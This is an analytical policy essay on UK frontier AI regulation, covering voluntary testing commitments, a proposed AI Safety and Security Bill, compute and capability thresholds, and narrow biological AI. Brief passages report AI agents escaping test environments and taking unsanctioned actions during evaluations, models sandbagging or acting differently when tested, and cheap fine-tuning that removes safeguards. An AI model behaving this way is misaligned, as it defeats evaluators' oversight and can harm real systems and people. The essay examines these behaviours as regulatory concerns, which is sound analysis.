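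A bill could avoid some of the objection by regulating the developer's conduct, for example by requiring it to report incidents or give independent evaluators access. A developer can meet these duties without foreseeing every use of its model, but the bill would still have to define which developers must comply.

### Why voluntary commitments might not last

In early 2024 the UK relied on promises from developers. Before the Bletchley summit, the technology secretary had asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Leading companies had also pledged to give the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) priority access to their systems. The government valued these arrangements because it could find out which measures worked before making any compulsory.

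It expected competition to make the promises harder to keep. Companies were racing to release more capable systems, and their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Voluntary arrangements would also be much harder to manage if more firms began building highly capable systems.

At Bletchley, developers had agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Within months, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access.

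Voluntary access has nevertheless produced results. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and with recruiting leading technical staff on below-private-sector salaries. But they warn that this way of working has been under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

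In 2024, ministers argued that companies might break their promises to get ahead of their rivals. They had not discussed pressure from the White House, which was the reported cause of the dispute over AISI's access to American models in September 2026. A UK statute would have been only a partial remedy. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of offering a model in the UK, but it cannot oblige the US government to let an American company hand the model over. A company that received conflicting instructions might release its model late in the UK or not at all.

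This dependence on goodwill also affects what AISI can say about regulation, because it cannot easily campaign for the power to demand access to models while it needs companies' cooperation to see them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. In October, AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

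Companies also made promises beyond access, which they interpret differently. Developers told MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its systems meet it. Former employees told the same inquiry that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

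### The government's conditions for legislating

In paragraph 76 of its 2024 response, the UK government set five conditions for considering binding measures, only one of which was doubt about voluntary measures. Existing mitigations would have to be no longer adequate, and the government would need to have identified targeted interventions that would reduce the risks. It would also have to lack sufficient confidence that all relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Finally, it would need to be confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

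Ministers were cautious because they feared that rules introduced too soon, even highly targeted ones, could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Their concern about rules going out of date was sensible, since a law written around the chatbots of early 2024 could easily have failed to cover agents, or risks that arise inside a company before it releases anything. Parliament can reduce this problem by putting the main duties in an Act and letting ministers update the details through regulations, although companies would then be less certain about what the law will require in a few years.

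In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told a committee that the country will capture the opportunity of AI only if people adopt it with trust. If he is right, some safety rules could help the industry, so concern about innovation can be a reason for rules as well as against them. How many rules would help is an empirical question that depends on what they cost.

A government that wants to wait can use these conditions to justify doing so, because all of them must be met and ministers decide when they are. The condition about voluntary measures is probably the easiest to meet, since one important developer refusing to cooperate should be enough. The last condition is the hardest, because it requires confidence about the effects of new duties before any company in the UK has had to follow them.

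The government also expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October 2026 (Rough, 2026), still describes disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament often legislates on subjects where experts disagree, and agreement on AI may take a very long time.

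### The bill that Labour promised

Labour made a firmer commitment in its 2024 general election manifesto, promising binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the new government set out its plans for Parliament in the King's Speech of July 2024. It said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models, and its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

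Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that legislation in 2025 would make the voluntary agreements on model testing legally binding, but the legislation did not appear that year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill while they tried to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now planned a more comprehensive bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

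The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill either. In August, a month after Burnham became prime minister, Narayan said that binding rules could follow if voluntary ones failed. By then Labour had returned to something close to the Conservative position of February 2024, which was to try voluntary measures first and legislate only if they proved inadequate. Narayan's promise in October to legislate "wherever necessary" did not change this, because he did not say what would make a law necessary.

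### The committee's proposal for a bill and a regulator

The most detailed recent case for legislation is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In it, eleven MPs from three parties identify ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety.

Several of the gaps concern information. The UK has no statutory power to obtain models for testing, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Other gaps concern control. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and it has no power to restrict or halt a deployment. Controls on training and internal use are insufficient, as are safeguards for models that cannot be recalled once released. The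 remaining gap, which Ms Smith faced, is the inadequate route to liability and redress.

The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. As the Society for Computers & Law explains, the bill would create a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division would spare AISI from policing the companies whose cooperation it needs.

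Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to give evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Including changes in use partly answers Wang and colleagues, because the regulator could respond to a new use without having to foresee it when the developer first released the system.

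The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also argues that safety and growth do not conflict. It says that businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems, have damaged trust. Using productivity estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the committee calculates that AI could make the UK economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This estimate does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

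Jurisdiction is the most serious practical problem for the proposed regulator. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most advanced models. Some of these models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, and a British regulator could not recall copies already downloaded. The committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development, but most of it happens abroad.

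Partly for this reason, the MPs treat duties on developers as one part of a wider programme. They also propose a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. They insist that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards in the UK. Ministers can reject all of these recommendations, since a select committee cannot require the government to introduce a bill.

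### The Prime Minister's four guardrails

Burnham set out his own position on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. He read aloud parts of a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute told him that companies are now using AI to build their next models. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

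His response was a call for international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
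- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency in 2027. In the meantime, AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and sent the Liaison Committee a letter, published that evening as Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

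The guardrails on openness and independent checks overlap with the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had identified twelve days earlier. The committee wants to bind developers through duties in UK law, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. In its statement, 10 Downing Street promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers, but does not mention an AI bill.

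An international agreement could reach the foreign developers that a UK law would struggle to control, if their governments signed and enforced it. The United States is unlikely to join. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Donald Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An agreement without the United States would leave out the home government of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it most needs to cover.

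Burnham has moved closer to the 2024 case for legislation in one respect. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI becomes more capable. But paragraph 76 required a government to determine that existing mitigations were "no longer adequate", a judgement about the present. Burnham had not publicly made that judgement by 1 December 2026, and the government had not introduced an AI bill.

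### A changing label

While the promise of legislation passed from one government to the next, the name for the AI it would cover kept changing.

| Date | Source | What the rules would cover | Definition offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2024 response | Highly capable general-purpose AI | Foundation models with a wide variety of tasks, at or above the level of the most advanced models |
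| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | "The most powerful AI models" | None |
| July 2024 | King's Speech | The most powerful AI models | None |
| November 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Frontier AI, and "designated high-risk systems" | Frontier AI can serve many purposes; designation would identify the high-risk systems |
| November 2026 | 10 Downing Street | Frontier AI models | None |

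Labour dropped "general-purpose" from its wording, which could therefore cover an exceptionally powerful model that works only in biology. Its manifesto referred to a "handful" of companies, which indicates how many developers Labour expected to regulate but not how to identify them.

The committee's description of frontier AI again refers to systems that serve many purposes, but it sets no level of performance, and an ordinary chatbot can also serve many purposes. Its phrase "high-risk" changes the criterion again, from what a system can do to how much harm it might cause. A specialist biological model could be high-risk without being general-purpose, while a leading general-purpose model with good safeguards might not be high-risk. A company slightly behind the market leaders could not tell from any of the labels used since February 2024 whether it would have to comply.

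## Measuring "highly capable": training compute and capability tests

A threshold is a measured level above which a rule applies, so such a company could use it to tell whether the rule covers it. In its 2024 response, the UK government proposed "dynamic thresholds" to identify the small number of developers it wanted to regulate. Its preliminary idea was to forecast capability from two proxies, training compute and capability benchmarking. The benchmarking would consist of tests in particular risk areas, which would help officials find where high capability leads to high risk.

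Officials thought the two proxies together could predict capabilities reasonably well, at least for the time being, though they might need a range of thresholds. They published no numbers, and one of their questions for further work was what a "compound threshold" would look like.

A regulator cannot test a model before it is trained, so it has to forecast the model's capability. It can only do this by plotting the test scores of earlier models against the compute used to train each one, then estimating where the planned model will fall. The forecast will be roughly right if capability rises smoothly with compute, but wrong if the developer has found a better training method or the model acquires an ability that earlier models lacked.

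### Estimating training compute

Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of a language model's training compute. N is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or part of a word. The usual approximation is:

C = 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more.

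Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) operations, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer can check this result against its hardware. Suppose it used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and kept them working at 40 per cent of that speed for 70 days. Multiplying these figures also gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An official with the cloud provider's bill could do the same calculation, so it would be hard to hide a large run on rented chips.

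The formula can overestimate or underestimate training compute. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only those. If the 200-billion-parameter model used 20 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 2.4 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the first estimate, although its advertised size would be the same.

The formula also leaves out some later training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, and the text it generates is not part of the original data. A developer that uses a lot of reinforcement learning has to add that compute separately.

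### The figures in force

The example model would be in scope under the EU's compute threshold but not under California's. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online guide to the Act, still showed that figure in the July 2026 version of the law. California's threshold is ten times higher. Under Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Schwab and colleagues explain.

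The EU also has a much lower figure, set in guidelines rather than the Act, of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this is an "indicative criterion" for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and it corresponds roughly to training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP with about 17 trillion tokens of training data.

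| Rule | Training compute | Legal status | Example model (2.4 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guide to what is general-purpose | More than 10²³ | Guidance, not binding | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | In force | Above |
| US Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | More than 10²⁶ | Revoked | Below |
| California's Senate Bill 53, frontier models | More than 10²⁶ | Enacted | Below |
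| UK | No figure | None | Not applicable |

The 2024 response contains no figure, and Parliament has not enacted one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore overstates the UK's position when it describes the country's emerging rules as working around "comparable benchmarks" to the European and American ones.

A UK compute threshold would determine which companies the law regulates. The lowest option, 10²³ FLOP, would cover many models. When the EU guidelines came out in 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. California's threshold is at the other end of the range. Schwab and colleagues note that Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada both fall below it on estimated compute, so a UK law with the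 same threshold would leave out both companies, and probably most others outside the United States and China.

### How a fixed figure ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of the improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table below applies three rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The sixfold rate is an illustrative value from the lower part of the range.

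| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed two years later | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² | About 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, in just over two years developers could train a model as capable as one that California regulates today with a tenth of the compute, which would put it far below California's threshold. At the fastest rate, the compute needed would fall within two years below the EU's guide figure for classing a model as general-purpose. The right reduction in a threshold over two years might therefore be a factor of nine or a factor of 3,600, and that range is too wide for Parliament to write a schedule of automatic reductions into an Act.

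*The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower the compute threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. As the necessary compute falls, it adds, training also becomes possible on small clusters of chips that no government monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, the approach would probably become unworkable.

Yet the governments that have complained most about the EU's threshold want to raise it. France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Their complaint also has some basis, because the largest training runs keep growing and more companies can afford what used to be a leading one. The UK government reported in 2023 that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million in a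 decade, which works out at about sixfold a year. If that continued, a threshold set at today's largest run would have to rise 36-fold in two years to match the largest run then.

So a compute threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but rise as developers spend more if it is meant to mark the leading models. This is the same problem as the two readings of "today's most advanced models". A government has to decide what its thresholds are meant to track, because promising to make them dynamic does not settle which way they should move.

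The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model belongs in the EU's systemic-risk class if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. It adds that the models included may change as society adapts to more advanced ones. In 2024, a handful of companies developed the models in the class.

The Commission can change the figure by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission had not done so by late July 2026, a year after it had planned to brief member states on an update. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments were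 still urging a change in April 2026, when the Commission had made no commitment and tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

The delay is a warning for the UK, because the Commission already had the kind of power that British ministers would need and did not use it. Moving slowly has some justification, since a company that plans a training run months ahead needs to know which rules will apply when the run finishes. A UK statute could address this by requiring ministers to review the figure every year and give companies notice of any change, but the threshold would then always be somewhat out of date.

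Efficiency also determines how long only the leading developers have a capability. Based on the figures in the table, a company with a tenth of a leader's compute would catch up with the leader's present model in about 25 months at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate, if it learned the same methods. If that company makes its model open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can use it. Ansari cites an argument that efficient open-weight models have already made it partly obsolete to regulate AI through a few owners of large computing clusters.

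This calculation probably overstates the lag, because the smaller company can also learn directly from the leader's model, which takes much less compute than rediscovering everything.

### What training compute misses

An AI model needs computation during training and again whenever someone uses it, a stage known as inference. Developers have found that a model often does better on hard problems when it does more computation at this stage.

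Generating one token takes about 2 × N operations, a third of what it takes to train on one. The example model would therefore have to generate 60 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A single task takes much less, but the amount varies widely. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If a user lets the model make 100 attempts, with 50,000 tokens of reasoning in each, the total is 2 × 10¹⁸, or 5,000 times as much, although the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

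Extra attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. A program either runs or crashes, and an attacker knows when a stolen password works. Extra attempts help less with a policy memo, because somebody has to read all 100 versions and choose one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* attributes recent advances, such as the claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids, to extra computation at inference, together with training on good examples of problem-solving and the incorporation of human attempts.

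None of the threshold rules that Ansari compares attaches any duty to inference. Ansari uses hypothetical numbers to show why this matters. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might require only 10²⁴ in a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer. The second model's training compute would then be a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's.

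A developer can also save training compute by starting from someone else's work. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student may come close to the teacher's performance on many tasks with far less training, so counting only the student's compute gives a misleadingly low figure. The EU guidelines partly address this by still counting smaller variants of a model as general-purpose if the larger model they came from met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

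Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically less than 1 per cent of the amount used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the example model, that is less than 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which can be enough to undo safeguards that the original developer trained into the model.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For the example model, the threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than thirty times what ordinary fine-tuning would use. If the company does not know the original figure and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

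A company that crosses the compute threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A business that adapts a chatbot for its customers will never come near the threshold, which is sensible. But someone who spends a few thousand pounds on removing a model's safeguards will not come near it either, and that person may be more dangerous than a company that retrains the whole model.

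A developer can sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters, with almost no new training. If each model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, both are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but their total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The word "cumulative" in Article 51 suggests that the two figures should be added. But the merged model may be no better than either original, so even a correct total can be a poor guide to what it can do.

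### The case for using compute anyway

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a company can estimate its training compute before it starts, because it knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU AI Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, rely on this. They say providers should know before a model is complete that it will cross the compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning. An official can then ask for a risk assessment while there is still time to change the plan. A test result arrives later, when the company has finished the model and spent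 the money.

A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. Governments could make access to the newest AI chips conditional on accepting oversight, because those chips are in short supply. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* notes that linking thresholds to the largest runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. This argument weakens as smaller runs become more capable, but it still applies to the most advanced models.

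Measuring inference instead of training compute would not be easy. A cloud company can identify a customer who books thousands of chips for months, but following millions of small requests, many of them generated by software, is much harder. Monitoring those requests would also intrude on users' privacy in a way that recording a training run does not. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 already had some supporting commercial technology, but none was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that was determined to evade it.

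Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful as a preliminary screen but cannot be the whole system. That seems right, and much of the disagreement then depends on what happens to a company whose model crosses the compute threshold. Including a model by mistake does little harm if the company only has to notify a regulator and submit to a test, but it could delay the company by months if it has to stop and obtain a licence.

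### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests are a more direct measure than training compute of what legislators care about. The UK government gave this work to AISI, whose evaluations were to cover safety-relevant capabilities, the safety and security of systems, and their effects on society. The results were meant to inform decisions and give early warning of the most concerning risks, but not to certify a system as "safe", because the government doubted that the available techniques could justify that.

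A legal threshold requires a score that a company could challenge in court, rather than proof that a model is safe. Small choices in the design of a test can change that score.

Evaluators can test an AI agent by letting it attempt an attack in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. If a law applied to models that succeed in at least half of their attempts, three successes in ten would not be enough to show that a model was below the threshold. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 7 to 65 per cent. More attempts would narrow the interval but take more time and money, especially for long tasks.

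The success rate for one attempt may also be the wrong figure. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty, if the attempts are independent. The chance over many attempts is the relevant figure if an attacker can retry without being noticed, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant if the first failure will trigger an alarm. A statute, or the technical rules under it, would have to specify how many attempts to allow.

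Evaluators must also decide what tools, memory and other support to give the model during a test. Ansari argues that these additions, known as a scaffold, can turn a base model of modest ability into a powerful agent, and that the capability lies as much in the scaffold as in the model. Schwab and colleagues hold that dangerous capabilities arise in training and pass to every system built on the model. Both are partly right. A scaffold cannot supply much knowledge of chemistry to a model that has none, but it can help a model reliably complete long tasks that it would otherwise complete only occasionally. A test with a poor scaffold will therefore underestimate the model, and someone may build a better scaffold soon after the model passes the test.

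A high score is more informative than a low one, because a model can fail at an attack that it is capable of completing. Uuk and colleagues worried that developers would make their models do badly on purpose to escape regulation. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, perhaps without its developer knowing, and the regulator would then learn little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Independent evaluators with close access to the model are more likely to notice either problem than officials who receive a table of results.

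Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026, AISI and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A law that required many more companies to run such tests would also have to set containment standards, or the tests could cause some of the harm they were meant to prevent.

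Capability tests also saturate, meaning that models come to score near the maximum. Suppose that regulators choose an exam on which the best model scores 60 per cent, and set the threshold at 80. For a while, only one or two leading models pass it. Later, twenty models score between 95 and 98 per cent, and the small differences may come from badly written questions or ones that have leaked into the training data. Regulators can then no longer use the exam to identify the most advanced models.

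As with compute, how much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is supposed to identify the leaders, as Box 1 requires, a saturated test is useless and officials need a harder one. If it marks a dangerous ability, the test may still work, because a model that can plan a serious attack is still dangerous when nineteen others can do the same. The law would then cover twenty developers rather than two, which is more than the UK government had in mind, but those twenty may be the ones that pose the risk.

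Replacing tests also makes it harder to compare models over time, since a score of 50 per cent on the new exam has no obvious equivalent on the old one. Article 51 allows the Commission to supplement its benchmarks and indicators as technology develops, but companies then have to learn each new standard and may dispute it.

### Combining the two

The UK government did not explain how it would combine training compute and capability tests. The choice affects how many models a law would cover, since it could apply only to models that exceed both thresholds or to any model that exceeds either.

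An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. Twenty models are above the compute threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones. The remaining two dangerous models are small, perhaps because their developers used distillation. The capability test correctly identifies 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, whatever their size. On average, the results would be:

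| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 8 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Test only | 9 | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Both thresholds | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Either threshold | 9.8 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 80 |

Requiring a model to meet both a compute threshold and a capability threshold is the cheapest way to use tests and places very few duties on harmless models. It fits the government's wish to regulate only a small number of developers. But it misses dangerous models more often than any other rule, because it excludes any model that falls below the compute threshold or that the test does not identify as highly capable.

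A rule that covers models above either threshold misses almost no dangerous models, but it covers about twice as many harmless models as dangerous ones. It also requires someone to test 80 models whose developers may be small companies or universities.

The gap between the two rules widens if the tests are easy to fool. If models or their developers hid dangerous abilities so well that the test caught only half of the dangerous models, the "both" rule would cover four out of ten. The "either" rule would still cover nine, because the eight large models would be in scope regardless of their scores.

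The EU uses a third design, in which compute creates a presumption. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is in the systemic-risk class unless its developer shows that its capabilities do not justify this, as Technology's Legal Edge describes. If developers' evidence were as reliable as the test in the example, this system would match the "both" rule, covering 7.2 dangerous models and 1.2 harmless ones. However, the developer has the burden of proof, so a borderline model stays in the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, so it could catch the two small dangerous models if it found out about them.

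For the risks with the strongest case for binding rules, such as biological weapons or loss of control, missing a dangerous model is much worse than burdening the developer of a harmless one. That supports the "either" rule, or at least a presumption like the EU's, but not heavy duties for every developer in scope. It is reasonable to ask the developers of about twenty harmless models to fill in a form, but not to pay for months of unnecessary safety work.

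With a range of thresholds, which the government has mentioned, a low compute figure could trigger notification and a short screening test. The expensive duties would apply only if the test result was worrying or the model's training compute exceeded a much higher figure. Ministers could then lower the first figure as efficiency improved, so that it still covered small but dangerous models, and raise the second as the largest training runs grew.

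## Narrow AI with dangerous abilities in one field

Many of the small but dangerous models that a compute threshold could miss are built for a single field. A protein-design model, for example, can need far less training compute than a leading chatbot and still do things that no chatbot can. In 2024 the UK government put such models in their own category, "highly capable narrow AI", but proposed no duties for the companies and universities that build them.

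The reasons are in paragraph 67 of the 2024 response. The UK government thought existing regulators were more likely to be able to regulate narrow systems effectively than general-purpose ones. It added that narrow systems with potentially dangerous capabilities "may require a different set of interventions", and promised to gather evidence on whether they would. Elsewhere in the response, it said developers of highly capable narrow systems might have to take on new responsibilities in future.

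The claim about regulators is that if a model has only one use, the regulator responsible for that use should be able to cope. This is the reverse of the argument for regulating general-purpose developers, but it assumes that a model with a narrow set of tasks also has a narrow set of uses.

### Three narrow systems and their regulators

Software that looks for signs of cancer in breast scans supports the government's claim. UK law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, so the medicines regulator, the MHRA, is responsible for it. The agency already had a programme on software and AI in medical devices in 2021, before the white paper. It can also ask precisely how many cancers the product misses. However, the MHRA's remit depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, not on how narrow the model is. If a laboratory used the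 same image-recognition model to sort cells for basic research, the model would probably not be a medical device.

Self-driving cars are also narrow, but existing regulators could not have regulated them under existing law, because road traffic law assumed that every car had a human driver. Parliament had to pass the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received royal assent three months after the government published its response. Under the Act, ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. They must also publish safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the system is in control, a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for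 how the car drives.

The Act covers what the vehicle does, so it applies whether or not the software is a foundation model. In 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The narrow task made the law easier to write, since people roughly agree on what good driving is, but Parliament still had to legislate.

Suppose a British university trains a model to propose new proteins, then publishes the code and parameters for anyone to download. The model does one kind of task, but it has many uses. A drug company might use it to design a medicine, a detergent manufacturer to design an enzyme, and a plant scientist to develop a more resistant crop. The MHRA would regulate the medicine, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would regulate laboratory work on genetically modified organisms. Neither is responsible for the model itself, and it is unclear whether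 any other regulator is.

The UK has strict laws on dangerous biology, which the former science department, DSIT, lists in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 regulates which sites can obtain, store and work with certain pathogens and toxins. Anyone who keeps a specified animal pathogen needs a licence. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, a person who develops a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification can go to prison for life. These laws cover organisms, toxins and genetic material, none of which a university handles when it publishes research software. A criminal who later used the software to make a weapon would break several of these laws, but by then nobody could recall the software.

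Research funders have some influence over the university. UKRI's *Managing risks of research misuse policy* sets out an approach that two public research councils share with the Wellcome Trust, a large charity. But funders are not regulators, and can set conditions only for work they pay for.

The government was therefore right about narrow products, which have a supplier and a stated purpose and usually need approval. It was probably wrong about narrow research tools, which include the ones most likely to have the "potentially dangerous capabilities" it was worried about.

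### What biological models do

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. With a protein design model, the user instead specifies a shape or function, and the model proposes sequences that might produce it.

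Genome models learn from DNA roughly as language models learn from text, often by predicting the next letter. A trained model can estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene, and can generate new sequences. Both outputs are predictions, so someone has to make the DNA and test it in a laboratory.

These abilities are useful for developing vaccines and medicines and for diagnosing genetic disease. They are also hard to separate from harmful ones, because knowing how a virus might change can help a researcher design a better vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" AI, which closely matches the name of the government's category. Their description does not require a foundation model, so it covers many tools that the wording of Box 1 may exclude.

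### The experiment the government cites

In its 2024 response, the UK government used an example from chemistry to illustrate the danger of narrow AI. It said that someone could maliciously use a model designed for drug discovery to create harmful compounds, citing a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

Urbina worked at a small American company whose software proposed new molecules as possible medicines. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, he and his colleagues tested whether the software would propose toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 that met their criteria. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and molecules new to the researchers.

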